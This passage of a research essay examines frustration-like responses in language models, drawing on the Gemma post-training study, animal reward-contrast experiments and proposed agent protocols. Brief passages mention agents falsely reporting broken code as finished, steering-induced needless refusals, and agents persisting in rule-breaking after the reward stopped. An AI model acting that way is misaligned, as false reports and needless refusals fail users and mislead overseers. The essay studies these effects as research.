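Mold is also a penalty rather than a missing reward, so psychologists would more readily compare it to a shock, which produces fear, than to an empty food box. A closer analogue of frustration would be a trajectory that ends on Path when the model had good reason to expect Gold. The experiment did not vary what the model expected, so it can't show whether Path would look like Mold in that case.

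It is unclear whether the emoji evoke any response outside the maze. Han has the impression that the trained model does not especially "like" the Gold emoji in other settings, though the group did not study this rigorously. If that is right, training taught the model to evaluate moves in the maze without making the emoji general signals of good or bad outcomes. It is also unknown whether the axis tracks the size of a trajectory's reward or only its sign.

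### Gemma and ordinary post-training

*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders) provides evidence from ordinary training by comparing models before and after post-training. In this study, Gemma 27B became increasingly frustrated as its answers were rejected.

Base models, which have only been pretrained, do not reliably take the assistant's part in a chat. The researchers therefore gave them the beginning of a reply and had them continue it:

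1. They took 20 highly frustrated replies by Gemma, half to impossible number puzzles and half to text questions.
2. They cut each puzzle reply 20 tokens after its start, while it was still neutral. They also cut every reply at the first emotional expression.
3. Claude paraphrased the fragments so that Gemma's style would not favor Gemma.
4. The base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo each continued every fragment 50 times, and another model scored the continuations for frustration from 0 to 10.

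The base models behaved similarly, with average frustration scores of 1.5 or lower on puzzles. Post-training raised frustration in Gemma and lowered it in Qwen and OLMo. From the neutral fragments, 6 percent of the post-trained Gemma's continuations were highly frustrated, compared with 2 percent for its base version and none for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo. Each model continued each of the ten fragments 50 times, so Gemma's rates correspond to about 30 and 10 of 500 continuations, and a few fragments could account for most of the difference.

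This is reasonably good evidence that post-training can strengthen or weaken a model's reaction to failure, but much weaker evidence of conditioning. The researchers had no access to Gemma's training data or intermediate versions, so they could not identify what had amplified the reaction. Google may have penalized Gemma in training after users rejected its answers, but human raters may just as easily have preferred profuse apologies. An anticipatory response should also appear as soon as the model meets the cue, but this reaction builds up over several rejections. On ordinary user requests, no model reached a high level of frustration before the third turn.

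#### Training the reaction away

The same researchers then trained Gemma out of most of this reaction. To obtain calm replies, they told Gemma that it was "naturally calm and centered" and added encouragement to each rejection. They kept only the calmest replies, deleted the reassuring text, and paired 280 of them with frustrated replies to the same kind of conversation. One pass of direct preference optimization (DPO) on these pairs reduced the average share of highly frustrated replies from 35 to 0.3 percent. The training pairs contained only number puzzles, but the training also reduced frustration with text questions, hostile users and longer conversations. Fine-tuning on 650 calm replies alone did not work.

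Two checks suggest that training weakened Gemma's negative reactions rather than only teaching it to hide them. Training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training all the layers, while training only layer 40 and above did not, so the change had to occur well before the output. The trained model also showed weaker signs of negative emotion in its middle layers, even while reading highly frustrated text.

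But the training did not help Gemma recover once a reply had become extremely distressed. When the researchers gave the trained model most of such a reply to continue, 38 percent of its continuations were still highly frustrated, about the same as for the base model. DPO seems to have weakened the connection between rejection and distress without removing the model's ability to continue distressed text. Rejection may have lost its power to evoke a distressed response that the model could still produce, or the model may simply have learned a calmer way to answer rejections and otherwise continued whatever text it was given.

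### Imitation, persona and agreement

The simplest alternative explanation is that models learned these reactions from human writing. People who write about failure also tend to write about doubt, giving up and starting again, so a model that predicts text well would benefit from a single direction that represents them all. This explains why the axis exists in pretrained models and why base models from different families express similar amounts of frustration. It does not explain why a model would place a card index at the negative end of the axis, since people do not write about card indexes as failures, or why post-training changed Gemma and Qwen in opposite directions. Models may well have learned the response by imitation, with later training determining what triggers it.

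Training could also produce a character that reacts badly to failure. *The Assistant Axis* describes a direction in a model's activations that measures how far the model is operating as its default assistant, a persona that developers cultivate in post-training. Gemma's assistant may be a self-critical character that responds to rejection with distress. The vocabulary of the frustrated replies fits this idea. Gemma's contained words such as "struggling", "myself" and "breath", while Gemini's tended to contain "unacceptable" and "inexcusable".

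The reassuring text partly tests the persona explanation, because it described a calmer character. In three-turn conversations it lowered Gemma's average frustration from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5 percent of replies were still highly frustrated. The persona therefore seems to explain some of the frustration but not all of it. However, the text also stated that proving a puzzle impossible counted as a win, so it changed the meaning of the failure as well as the character. Having the model write as someone else would help separate the two explanations, because a reaction that belongs to the assistant persona should disappear, while a conditioned response to the cue should remain.

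#### An axis for both good and true

The functional welfare axis might also represent something less specific than how well things are going. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct support or oppose 175 statements, such as the claim that abortion should be legal. They found the direction along which the model's activations varied most. Projections onto this direction had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's choices.

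The researchers derived two more directions, one from a task of judging whether words were positive or negative and one from a task of judging whether statements such as "a comes before b" were right. Readings on the original direction correlated with those on the new ones at 0.96 and 0.995. The researchers call the shared direction the Valence-Assent Axis because it seems to combine what the model treats as good with what it accepts as true. Steering along it changed the model's choice between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana".

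Steering also affected the reasons the model gave. When the researchers pushed it toward accepting that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary, its stated reason was that "i" comes before "h". Similar effects appeared in all eight models they tested.

If the welfare axis is largely this axis, the maze results have a more modest explanation. Backtracking means rejecting a step of reasoning, refusal means rejecting a request, and uncertainty means rejecting an answer. Steering toward "no" or "wrong" could produce all three, as well as negative self-descriptions. Training on the maze would then have taught the model only that moving onto Mold is a wrong answer, not that the move is bad for its goals. Supervised fine-tuning should have the same effect, since it also teaches which answers are right.

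The near-perfect correlations overstate how similar the directions are. If true and false statements form two tight clusters in the activations, readings along any two directions that separate the clusters will correlate at almost 1, even if the directions differ greatly. Lu and colleagues also took the activations from the last token before the answer, where a model about to answer "right" or "positive" may use the same signal for an affirmative reply. The steering results are better evidence that the tasks share a mechanism.

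Some evidence suggests that the two axes differ. In the smaller models, the Valence-Assent Axis matched the model's own answers better than the correct ones, so it seems to reflect what the model believes. The welfare axis separated correct from incorrect answers even when confidence was similar. True but unwelcome statements would test the difference directly. If an agent has just deleted a user's files and reads "You deleted the user's files", an agreement signal should be high and a welfare signal low.

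### Registering failure and overreacting to it

An anticipatory response to failure can be useful. Suppose a coding agent normally succeeds 70 percent of the time, but only 25 percent of the time on tasks with a certain label. An agent that lowers its estimate of success to 25 percent when it reads the label has registered the risk, and might then test its code earlier or warn the user. An agent overreacts if it lowers its estimate to 2 percent, refuses an unrelated harmless request, or throws away working code. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma overreacted by changing its confidence too much in response to disagreement.

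Readings along the functional welfare axis distinguish correct from incorrect answers, which is useful for monitoring, but pushing activations toward its negative end produces unhelpful refusals and excessive backtracking. A developer who wanted a more resilient agent might train its activations during failed runs to resemble those during successful ones. This would probably reduce refusals, but the agent might also stop detecting its failures. It could then report a broken program as finished, which would be worse for the user than excessive apologies.

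It is not known whether the training on 280 pairs changed only Gemma's overreaction to failure or also its ability to recognize a failed attempt. *Gemma Needs Help* reports no loss on tests of mathematics, science, reasoning, truthfulness and emotional understanding, so the training did not teach Gemma to abandon hard problems. But these tests do not measure whether it can still recognize failure. Researchers could give the original and trained versions an impossible puzzle and ask, after each rejected answer, how likely that answer was to be right. If the training removed only the overreaction, both versions should give equally low estimates.

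### What a cue-specific test would need

To show that training has created an anticipatory response, researchers would have to find that a cue evokes the response because of what followed that cue in training. The maze experiment came close, but its cues were tiles that the model moved onto, and the reactions were measured with other material. In a smaller example from preference training, Jiang and colleagues trained ten copies of Qwen3-8B to avoid a certain word, and the share of trials in which that word had the lowest internal value among the options rose from 21.9 to 27.3 percent. This effect was specific to a word, but the word was an option the model learned not to choose, not a signal that a task would fail.

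A fuller test could attach meaningless labels to coding tasks. Since a cue has to affect a choice for reinforcement learning to act on it, the agent would be able to submit a program for 1 point if it passed or skip the task for a certain 0.3 points. The harness would control the success rate by making the hidden tests easier or harder:

| Label | Success rate early in training | Success rate late in training | Better choice late in training |
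|---|---|---|---|
| Zelt | 90% | 10% | Skip |
| Brin | 10% | 10% | Skip |
| Morv | 90% | 90% | Submit |

Zelt and Brin tasks end up with the same odds of success, but only Zelt tasks have a history of lost reward. The labels would swap roles in some copies of the model, in case one label sounds unpleasant. Another copy would never attempt a Zelt task but would read documents stating that Zelt tasks usually fail.

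After training, the researchers would fix the weights and put a label in an unrelated task in a fresh context, for instance as part of a file name. They would read the welfare axis right after the label, before any result, using a direction derived from other material such as the emoji maze. They would also measure confidence, refusals and backtracking on tasks that the model normally completes. The explanations predict different results:

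| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Anticipatory frustration | A more negative reading for Zelt than for Brin or Morv |
| Learned odds of success | Equally negative readings for Zelt and Brin, and for Zelt in the copy that only read about it |
| Imitation of human text | No difference between labels |
| Trained persona | A negative reading for Zelt only when the model writes as the assistant |
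| Agreement axis | True statements next to Zelt seem less true to the model |

The comparison between Zelt and Brin matters most, because a negative reading for both would show only that the model had learned which tasks tend to fail. If only Zelt produced a negative reading, the researchers could cancel that reading at the label and leave the rest of the text unchanged. If the agent then stopped hesitating over an ordinary file, that would show the label had been causing the hesitation through the axis.

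## Testing agents with reward reductions and extinction

Experimenters can look for frustration in a trained model by changing only the rewards in its context, whereas attaching new cues to failure requires another round of training. Psychologists have made similar changes to animals' rewards since the 1920s. Their experiments distinguish a reaction to disappointment from an ordinary adjustment to a smaller reward.

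### Reward reductions in animals

In 1928, Elliott trained rats to run through a maze for bran mash and then replaced the mash with sunflower seeds, which rats like less. According to *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality*, the rats ran more slowly and entered more blind alleys than rats that had always received seeds. Crespi later got a similar result in a runway by reducing the amount of food.

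A rat whose reward is reduced may run more slowly simply because the new reward is smaller. But if it runs more slowly than rats that have always received the smaller reward, its experience of the larger reward must be affecting it. This effect is called successive negative contrast, and the psychologist Charles Flaherty studied it in detail.

Daniel (2025), in *Are mice a bad model for successive negative contrast?*, describes the standard procedure. Rats drink a 32 percent sugar solution for 5 minutes a day over 10 days, then a 4 percent solution for 5 days. A control group gets 4 percent throughout. After the reduction, the rats drink less than the controls, and they typically recover within three to five days. Daniel contrasts this with two other patterns:

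- The animal adjusts at once to the smaller reward and behaves like the controls. It only needs to track the present reward.
- The animal adjusts gradually, or carries on as if the large reward were still there. A habit that weakens slowly would explain this.

In a runway, contrast takes longer to appear. The rat runs before it reaches the food, so its first run after the reduction can't show a reaction. In Crespi's experiment, the difference in speed peaked about four to six trials after the change.

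Animals can show contrast by responding for longer or changing their preference, as well as by doing less. Green and colleagues describe rats whose reward for pressing a lever fell from 4 pellets to 1. These rats held the lever down longer than rats trained on 1 pellet. In another experiment, one lever came with 12 pellets and another with 2. When the experimenters cut the 12 pellets to 2, the rats switched their preference to the lever whose reward had not changed, although both levers now came with the same number of pellets.

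Many researchers take contrast as a sign of an unpleasant emotion, though others dispute this. Some of the evidence comes from drug studies. In those that Green and colleagues review, the anti-anxiety drug chlordiazepoxide reduced contrast on the second day of the weaker solution but not on the first. The drug seems to act on a conflict between wanting the sugar and avoiding another disappointment, and the rat can have this conflict only after it has tasted the weaker solution.

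Even closely related species differ in whether they show contrast. Daniel gave 64 mice the procedure that produces contrast in rats, using several strengths of solution, and found none. Mice can tell strong solutions from weak ones, so failing to find contrast in a language model would be only weak evidence that the model has no expectancy.

### Extinction after continuous and partial reward

In an extinction experiment, the reward stops. Animals and people usually persist longer after being rewarded only some of the time than after being rewarded every time. *Working Memory and Reinforcement Schedule Jointly Determine Reinforcement Learning in Children* reports this pattern in children who learned a rule for a sequence of responses. Children rewarded for every correct response followed the rule 74.9 percent of the time during training and 51.3 percent after the rewards stopped. Among children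 rewarded for only some correct responses, the figure fell less, from 65.7 to 58.7 percent.

Amsel explained such persistence by proposing that animals on partial reward learn to keep responding despite anticipatory frustration. Other explanations don't involve emotion. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes one in which an animal stops after a certain number of expected rewards have failed to arrive. If that number is five, the animal stops after 5 trials if it expected a reward on every trial, and after 10 if it expected a reward on half of them.

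*Avian Emotions* describes another explanation, which applies when trials follow each other closely. The animal still has a trace of the last outcome when the next trial begins. An animal trained with partial reward has learned to respond after both reward and non-reward, so extinction is familiar to it, while one trained with continuous reward has never had to respond after a non-reward. A language model is an extreme case, because every earlier outcome is still in its context when it makes the next choice.

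### Relative value in language models

The closest early work on language models is *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024), in which models chose between slot machines in four fixed pairs. The average payoffs in each pair were $15 and $18; $21 and $24; $27 and $30; and $33 and $36. Each pair appeared five times, and the prompt listed what both machines had paid in every earlier round.

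A transfer test then used all 28 possible pairs of machines, without further feedback. The $18 machine had been the better one in its original pair and the $21 machine the worse one, so a model that had learned only relative values would wrongly choose the $18 machine. The table shows the percentage of 30 runs in which GPT-4 Turbo chose the higher-paying machine.

| Record of past payoffs | $18 or $21 | $24 or $27 | $30 or $33 | $18 or $33 |
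|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of rounds | 17 | 13 | 13 | 90 |
| Differences stated ("3 dollars more") | 3 | 3 | 3 | 63 |
| Plain list, but the model first estimates each payoff | 97 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Each payoff on a separate line | 87 | 80 | 80 | 100 |

With the plain list, GPT-4 Turbo usually made the wrong choice when the machines differed by $3, although the prompt contained all the numbers it needed. Habit can't explain this, because the record did not include the model's own choices. Llama-2-70B showed no clear bias with the plain list but showed a strong bias when the record stated the differences.

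In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024), the same group extended the test to five tasks and four models. Stating the differences raised average accuracy on the original pairs from 75 to 82 percent but lowered it on the transfer test from 77 to 73 percent. A simple learning model described most of the choices well. It gives each payoff a value of

value = (1 − ω) × absolute + ω × relative

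The absolute term runs from 0 for the lowest payoff in the task to 1 for the highest. The relative term is 1 for the better machine in a pair and 0 for the worse. In the task with four pairs, the $18 machine has an absolute value of (18 − 15)/(36 − 15), or 0.14, and a relative value of 1. The $21 machine has an absolute value of 0.29 and a relative value of 0. The learner prefers the $18 machine to the $21 machine if ω is above 0.125, but would prefer it to a machine that paid $33 only if ω were above 0.42. The average fitted ω was 0.13 with plain records and 0.26 with stated differences. A small weight on relative value can therefore produce GPT-4 Turbo's errors between machines with similar payoffs.

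The group also ran the pretrained Gemma-7B on the four pairs. When the record stated the differences, the model chose the machine with the higher relative value 91 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent for an ideal player. With the plain record, it did so 61 percent of the time, close to the ideal player's rate, and so showed no bias. The bias in this model seems to depend on the words "more" and "less" in the record.

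The models in these experiments date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The experiments also tested a different comparison from the one in frustration theory. Each payoff appeared next to the payoff of the other machine in the pair, and no machine ever started paying less than it had before. A model could therefore show the whole bias by comparing two numbers on the same line, without expecting any particular payoff.

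*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) adapted Tolman's experiments in which rats explored a maze before it contained food, but its models learned through changes to their weights rather than at inference time. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) found that pairs of agents kept breaking rules after learning that the reward for it had stopped, but quit when the experimenter wiped their memory. This is the closest study to an extinction test in language-model agents, though it did not compare partial with continuous reward. No study appears to have reduced a language model's reward and compared the model with one that always had the smaller reward.

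### Measures that respond to incentives

Rats show contrast in how they run and drink. The obvious substitute measure for an agent is the effort it puts into a task, but a promised outcome may not affect that effort at all.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities, and used the choices to rank the outcomes by each model's preference. They then gave the models four kinds of writing task. The prompt promised that if the text won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome from the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Judges who could not see the promise preferred the text written for the favored outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

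Other changes to the prompt did improve the models' writing. Texts written under an instruction to make the greatest possible effort won 76.8 percent of comparisons, and texts written when the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2 percent. Texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 percent against texts with no cause attached. This suggests that the models processed the promised outcome, and it counts against the objection that they ignored the promises because they recognized that the scenario wasn't real.

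*Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that a strong effort prompt did not improve scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding. The models were apparently already doing their best, so error rates on such tests are a poor way to detect a drop in motivation.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found that models' choices responded to incentives more reliably than their effort did. The five models they tested chose a task more often when promised money for it and avoided one described as futile. Once a model had started, telling it that the task was futile or meaningless reduced its effort and the length of its answer, but promises of reward had mixed effects.

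| Measure | What to count | Evidence that it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Optional checks, and blind ratings of the work | Responds to instructions and futility, but not reliably to rewards |
| Persistence | Failed searches before the agent gives up | Untested with rewards |
| Quitting | Tasks that the agent abandons | Possible if the prompt offers a way out |
| Switching | Tasks that the agent leaves for another source of points | Choices respond to promised money |
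| Error rate | False statements in the work | Little room to change on standard tests |

Most agents have no action for quitting. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (2025) added a prompt instruction that let an agent end its run by writing "EXIT". The study also tried calling the model separately after each action to decide whether to stop. In a test of frustration, the agent's own exit is the better measure, because the separate call might stop a run that the agent would have continued.

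### A protocol

A direct test could use short incident reports, which explain why a piece of software failed. Effort instructions improved this kind of writing in all seven of Zhou and Ackerman's models. Each run would consist of 20 reports:

1. The agent receives a description of a failure and a list of log files. It can open as many files as it likes.
2. It submits a report, writes "EXIT", or moves to another queue where every report pays 1 point.
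3. The harness pays a fixed number of points for any complete report, whatever its quality, and adds the payment to the context.
4. In the groups whose pay changes, the 13th payment comes with an explanation that the rate for the queue has changed for good, for reasons unrelated to the agent's work.

The prompt asks the agent to earn points. There are four groups:

| Group | Points for reports 1–12 | Points for reports 13–20 | Purpose |
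|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced | 10 | 2 | Experiences the loss |
| Always low | 2 | 2 | Shows normal behavior at 2 points |
| Always high | 10 | 10 | Shows whether the measure responds to reward |
| Increased | 2 | 10 | Shows the effect of any change in pay |

The experimenters should run the two constant groups first. If agents open as many files for 2 points as for 10, the number of files does not respond to reward in this setting, and the experimenters should choose another measure. They should also check that the always-low group's level is far enough above zero for another group to fall below it. They should state in advance which direction would count as contrast, because rats drink less after a reward reduction but hold levers down longer.

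Suppose the always-high group opens 9 files per report and the always-low group opens 6. The reduced group writes its 13th report before it learns of the cut, so the comparison covers reports 14 to 20:

- If the reduced group opens 6 files, it is tracking the present reward.
- If it opens 8, it is adjusting slowly.
- If it opens 4, it shows contrast.

Daniel found that researchers often make the wrong comparison, between the change in the shifted group (here, the reduced group) and the change in the constant group (here, the always-low group). In this example, the reduced group would change by −3, −1 or −5 files and the always-low group by 0, so all three patterns could produce a significant result, but only −5 is contrast. The right test compares the two groups' behavior after the cut.

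The experiment would need about 340 independent runs in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. The runs should use different failures and different wordings, since 340 samples from one prompt would show only how the model responds to that prompt.

#### The expected time course

The error should shrink as the agent gets used to the lower reward. In the second paper by Hayes and colleagues, models given plain records learned more slowly from outcomes that contradicted their expectations (an average learning rate of 0.17) than from those that confirmed them (0.48). If an agent expects 10 points and closes 17 percent of the gap after each reward, its error is −8 at the first reward of 2 points, −4.6 at the fourth and −2.2 at the eighth, so contrast should fade over the last reports. But this agent would still expect almost 4 points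 at the end, so its behavior could also look like slow adjustment.

The experimenters could measure the expectation directly by asking the agent how many points it expects. They should ask in a separate copy of the run, because asking in the main run could remove the contrast, just as asking GPT-4 Turbo to estimate payoffs before it chose removed its bias.

### Ruling out other explanations

#### Knowledge of the experiments

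Language models are trained on text about experiments that reduce rats' sugar rewards, so a model that recognizes the design may reproduce the textbook result. Using neutral symbols as rewards makes this less likely. The harness could give the agent symbols such as "◇" and "□", and the agent would learn only from experience that one exchanges for more computing time than the other. The experimenters would swap the symbols' values in half of the runs. They could also show finished transcripts to fresh copies of the model, ask what the experiment was testing, and check whether contrast is stronger in the versions of the experiment that the copies recognize.

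#### Acting like a disappointed person

Even with neutral symbols, a model can still continue the story of someone whose pay has fallen. A stronger control, like the one for failure histories, attributes the first 12 reports to another agent whose queue the model is taking over. If the model still works less than the always-low group, it is responding to the story, and the effect doesn't require the model itself to have lost reward.

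Another check is to reverse the goal, as in the test of whose error a model represents. If the user wants the agent to spend as few points as possible from a shared budget, only an agent that imitates people after a pay cut should still seem disappointed by a reduction in points.

#### A change in the rules

A reward of 2 after a series of 10s looks like a bad grade. An agent might respond by opening more files to improve its work, or fewer because its earlier effort had not helped. The explanation that comes with the 13th reward is meant to prevent both inferences. It has to arrive with the reward because an earlier explanation would lower the agent's expectation in advance, and any prediction error would then occur at the announcement.

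The increased-reward group controls for the effect of changing the reward rule. If any new rule makes agents cautious or careless, this group should react in the same way as the reduced-reward group. The two groups should differ if agents react only to reductions.

#### Context length and imitation

All groups read and write 20 reports, but an agent that expects 10 points may write longer ones. Because models tend to imitate their earlier output, the reduced group might also keep opening 9 files after the reward cut, which would hide any contrast.

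To prevent this, the experimenters could write the first 12 reports themselves and give every group the same ones, changing only the payments. A history the model did not write may affect it less than its own would, so running both versions would be best. If contrast appears only with the prepared reports, imitation was probably hiding it when the model wrote its own.

#### Two queues in one run

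Animals can show contrast in one setting and not in another. In *Contexts Control Negative Contrast and Restrict the Expression of Flavor Preference Conditioning*, the same animals got 32 percent sugar in one setting and 4 percent in the other, then 4 percent in both. After the change, they drank about the same amount in each setting, but for the first two minutes they licked in shorter bursts in the one that used to have the stronger solution.

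A model could likewise take reports from two queues. One queue would give 10 points and later 2, while the other would always give 2. Both histories would be in the same context, so context length and general caution could not explain a difference between the queues. After the cut, the harness would notify the agent that both queues will keep giving 2 points, then let it choose between them. An agent that tracks the current reward should have no preference. An agent that averages the whole record, or remembers which queue was relatively better, should prefer the queue that used to give 10. Only contrast predicts a preference for the other queue, as in the rats with two levers.

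#### Deleting the history and changing the activations

Because the weights are fixed, deleting the whole history must remove the contrast, so that deletion mainly tests whether the experimenters have found every copy of the record. A more informative test deletes only the payments for reports 1 to 12 and keeps the reports. If the contrast remains, it does not depend on those payments.

Experimenters with access to the activations could also use a separate bandit task to look for a feature like the TD-like ones in Llama. They would then hold that feature at its normal level while the agent reads the first reduced payments. If the comparison causes the contrast, the reduced group should behave like the always-low group but still answer correctly when asked what the queue pays. A change of the same size in a random direction should have no such effect. Conversely, adding a negative error to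 the always-low group's activations should make that group behave as if its pay had just fallen.

The timing of the intervention matters, as it did with the drug. Intervening at the moment of payment would affect the agent's reaction to the loss, while intervening at the start of the next report would affect whatever the agent expects by then.

### Why persistence after partial reward is weak evidence

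The same setup can test extinction. One group of agents would get 10 points for 95 percent of its reports and another for 50 percent, and then the points would stop without notice. An agent that only reasons about probabilities would keep working longer after partial reward, so this result would not show that the agents had learned to tolerate frustration.

Suppose each agent starts with a 1 percent suspicion that payment has stopped for good, and quits when it is at least 95 percent sure. An unpaid report is certain if payment has stopped. If payment continues, an unpaid report has a probability of 5 percent in one group and 50 percent in the other. After n unpaid reports in a row, the odds that payment has stopped are

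odds = (1/99) × 20ⁿ after reward 95 percent of the time

odds = (1/99) × 2ⁿ after reward 50 percent of the time

A certainty of 95 percent corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. The agent on nearly continuous reward passes this threshold after 3 unrewarded reports, and the agent on partial reward passes it after 11. The large difference in persistence comes entirely from how soon each agent can tell that something has changed.

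Imitation would produce the same result, because the partial record contains many examples of an agent submitting another report after an unpaid one and the nearly continuous record has almost none.

Telling both groups that rewards have ended would remove the uncertainty, so a rational agent in either group would stop at once. If agents still persisted longer after partial reward, uncertainty could not explain it, though a habit copied from the record still could. Cahyono's agents show that such persistence can occur.

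A better test for frustration would add a second task, as Amsel added a second runway. After each report, the agent would work on an unrelated puzzle that always earns 1 point. A missing reward for the report provides no information about the puzzle. If the agent works harder on the puzzle after an unrewarded report, or gives up on it sooner, the missing reward has had an effect beyond the information it provides. According to frustration theory, this effect should be larger in the group that expected a reward 95 percent of the time. The experimenters would again need a version in which the unrewarded report belongs to another agent.

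### What each result would support

The table covers both experiments. "Contrast" means that the reduced group does less than the always-low group after the reward is cut, or does more if the experimenters predicted an increase.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The reduced group stays at the always-high level | Imitation of earlier reports, or no response to the cut |
| It moves gradually toward the always-low level | A slowly changing estimate or habit |
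| It moves straight to the always-low level | Tracking of the present reward, with no sign of a comparison |
| Contrast, and the increased group reacts in the same way | A reaction to any change in the rules |
| Contrast only with ordinary words such as "points" | Associations with the words, or recognition of the experiment |
| Contrast, equally strong when the history belongs to another agent | Continuation of a story about loss |
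| Contrast with neutral symbols and only for the agent's own history, larger after larger cuts, and fading with time | An expectancy, a comparison and an after-effect |
| The same, and controlling an error-like feature removes it | Strong evidence that the comparison causes the after-effect |
| Longer persistence after partial reward, with no notice that payment has ended | Rational inference, imitation or frustration |
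| A missing payment affects an unrelated puzzle, more so after frequent payment | An after-effect that depends on expectation |

A null result would be least informative if the always-high and always-low groups also did not differ, because the test could not have detected contrast. If those groups differed clearly and the reduced group went straight to the always-low group's level, the result would be evidence against frustration in that model and setting. It would not rule out an expectancy, as the mice show.

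### A note on ethics

Daniel worked under a protocol approved by a university animal-care committee, as is normally required for research that deliberately disappoints animals. Whether the corresponding state in a model would matter morally is uncertain, but some precautions are easy to take. Experimenters can try the design on simple simulated learners first, run no more copies than the statistics require, and keep the exit available without penalty. They can cut points without adding threats or insults. If they must intervene on activations, weakening an error-like feature is a more cautious first step than amplifying distress.
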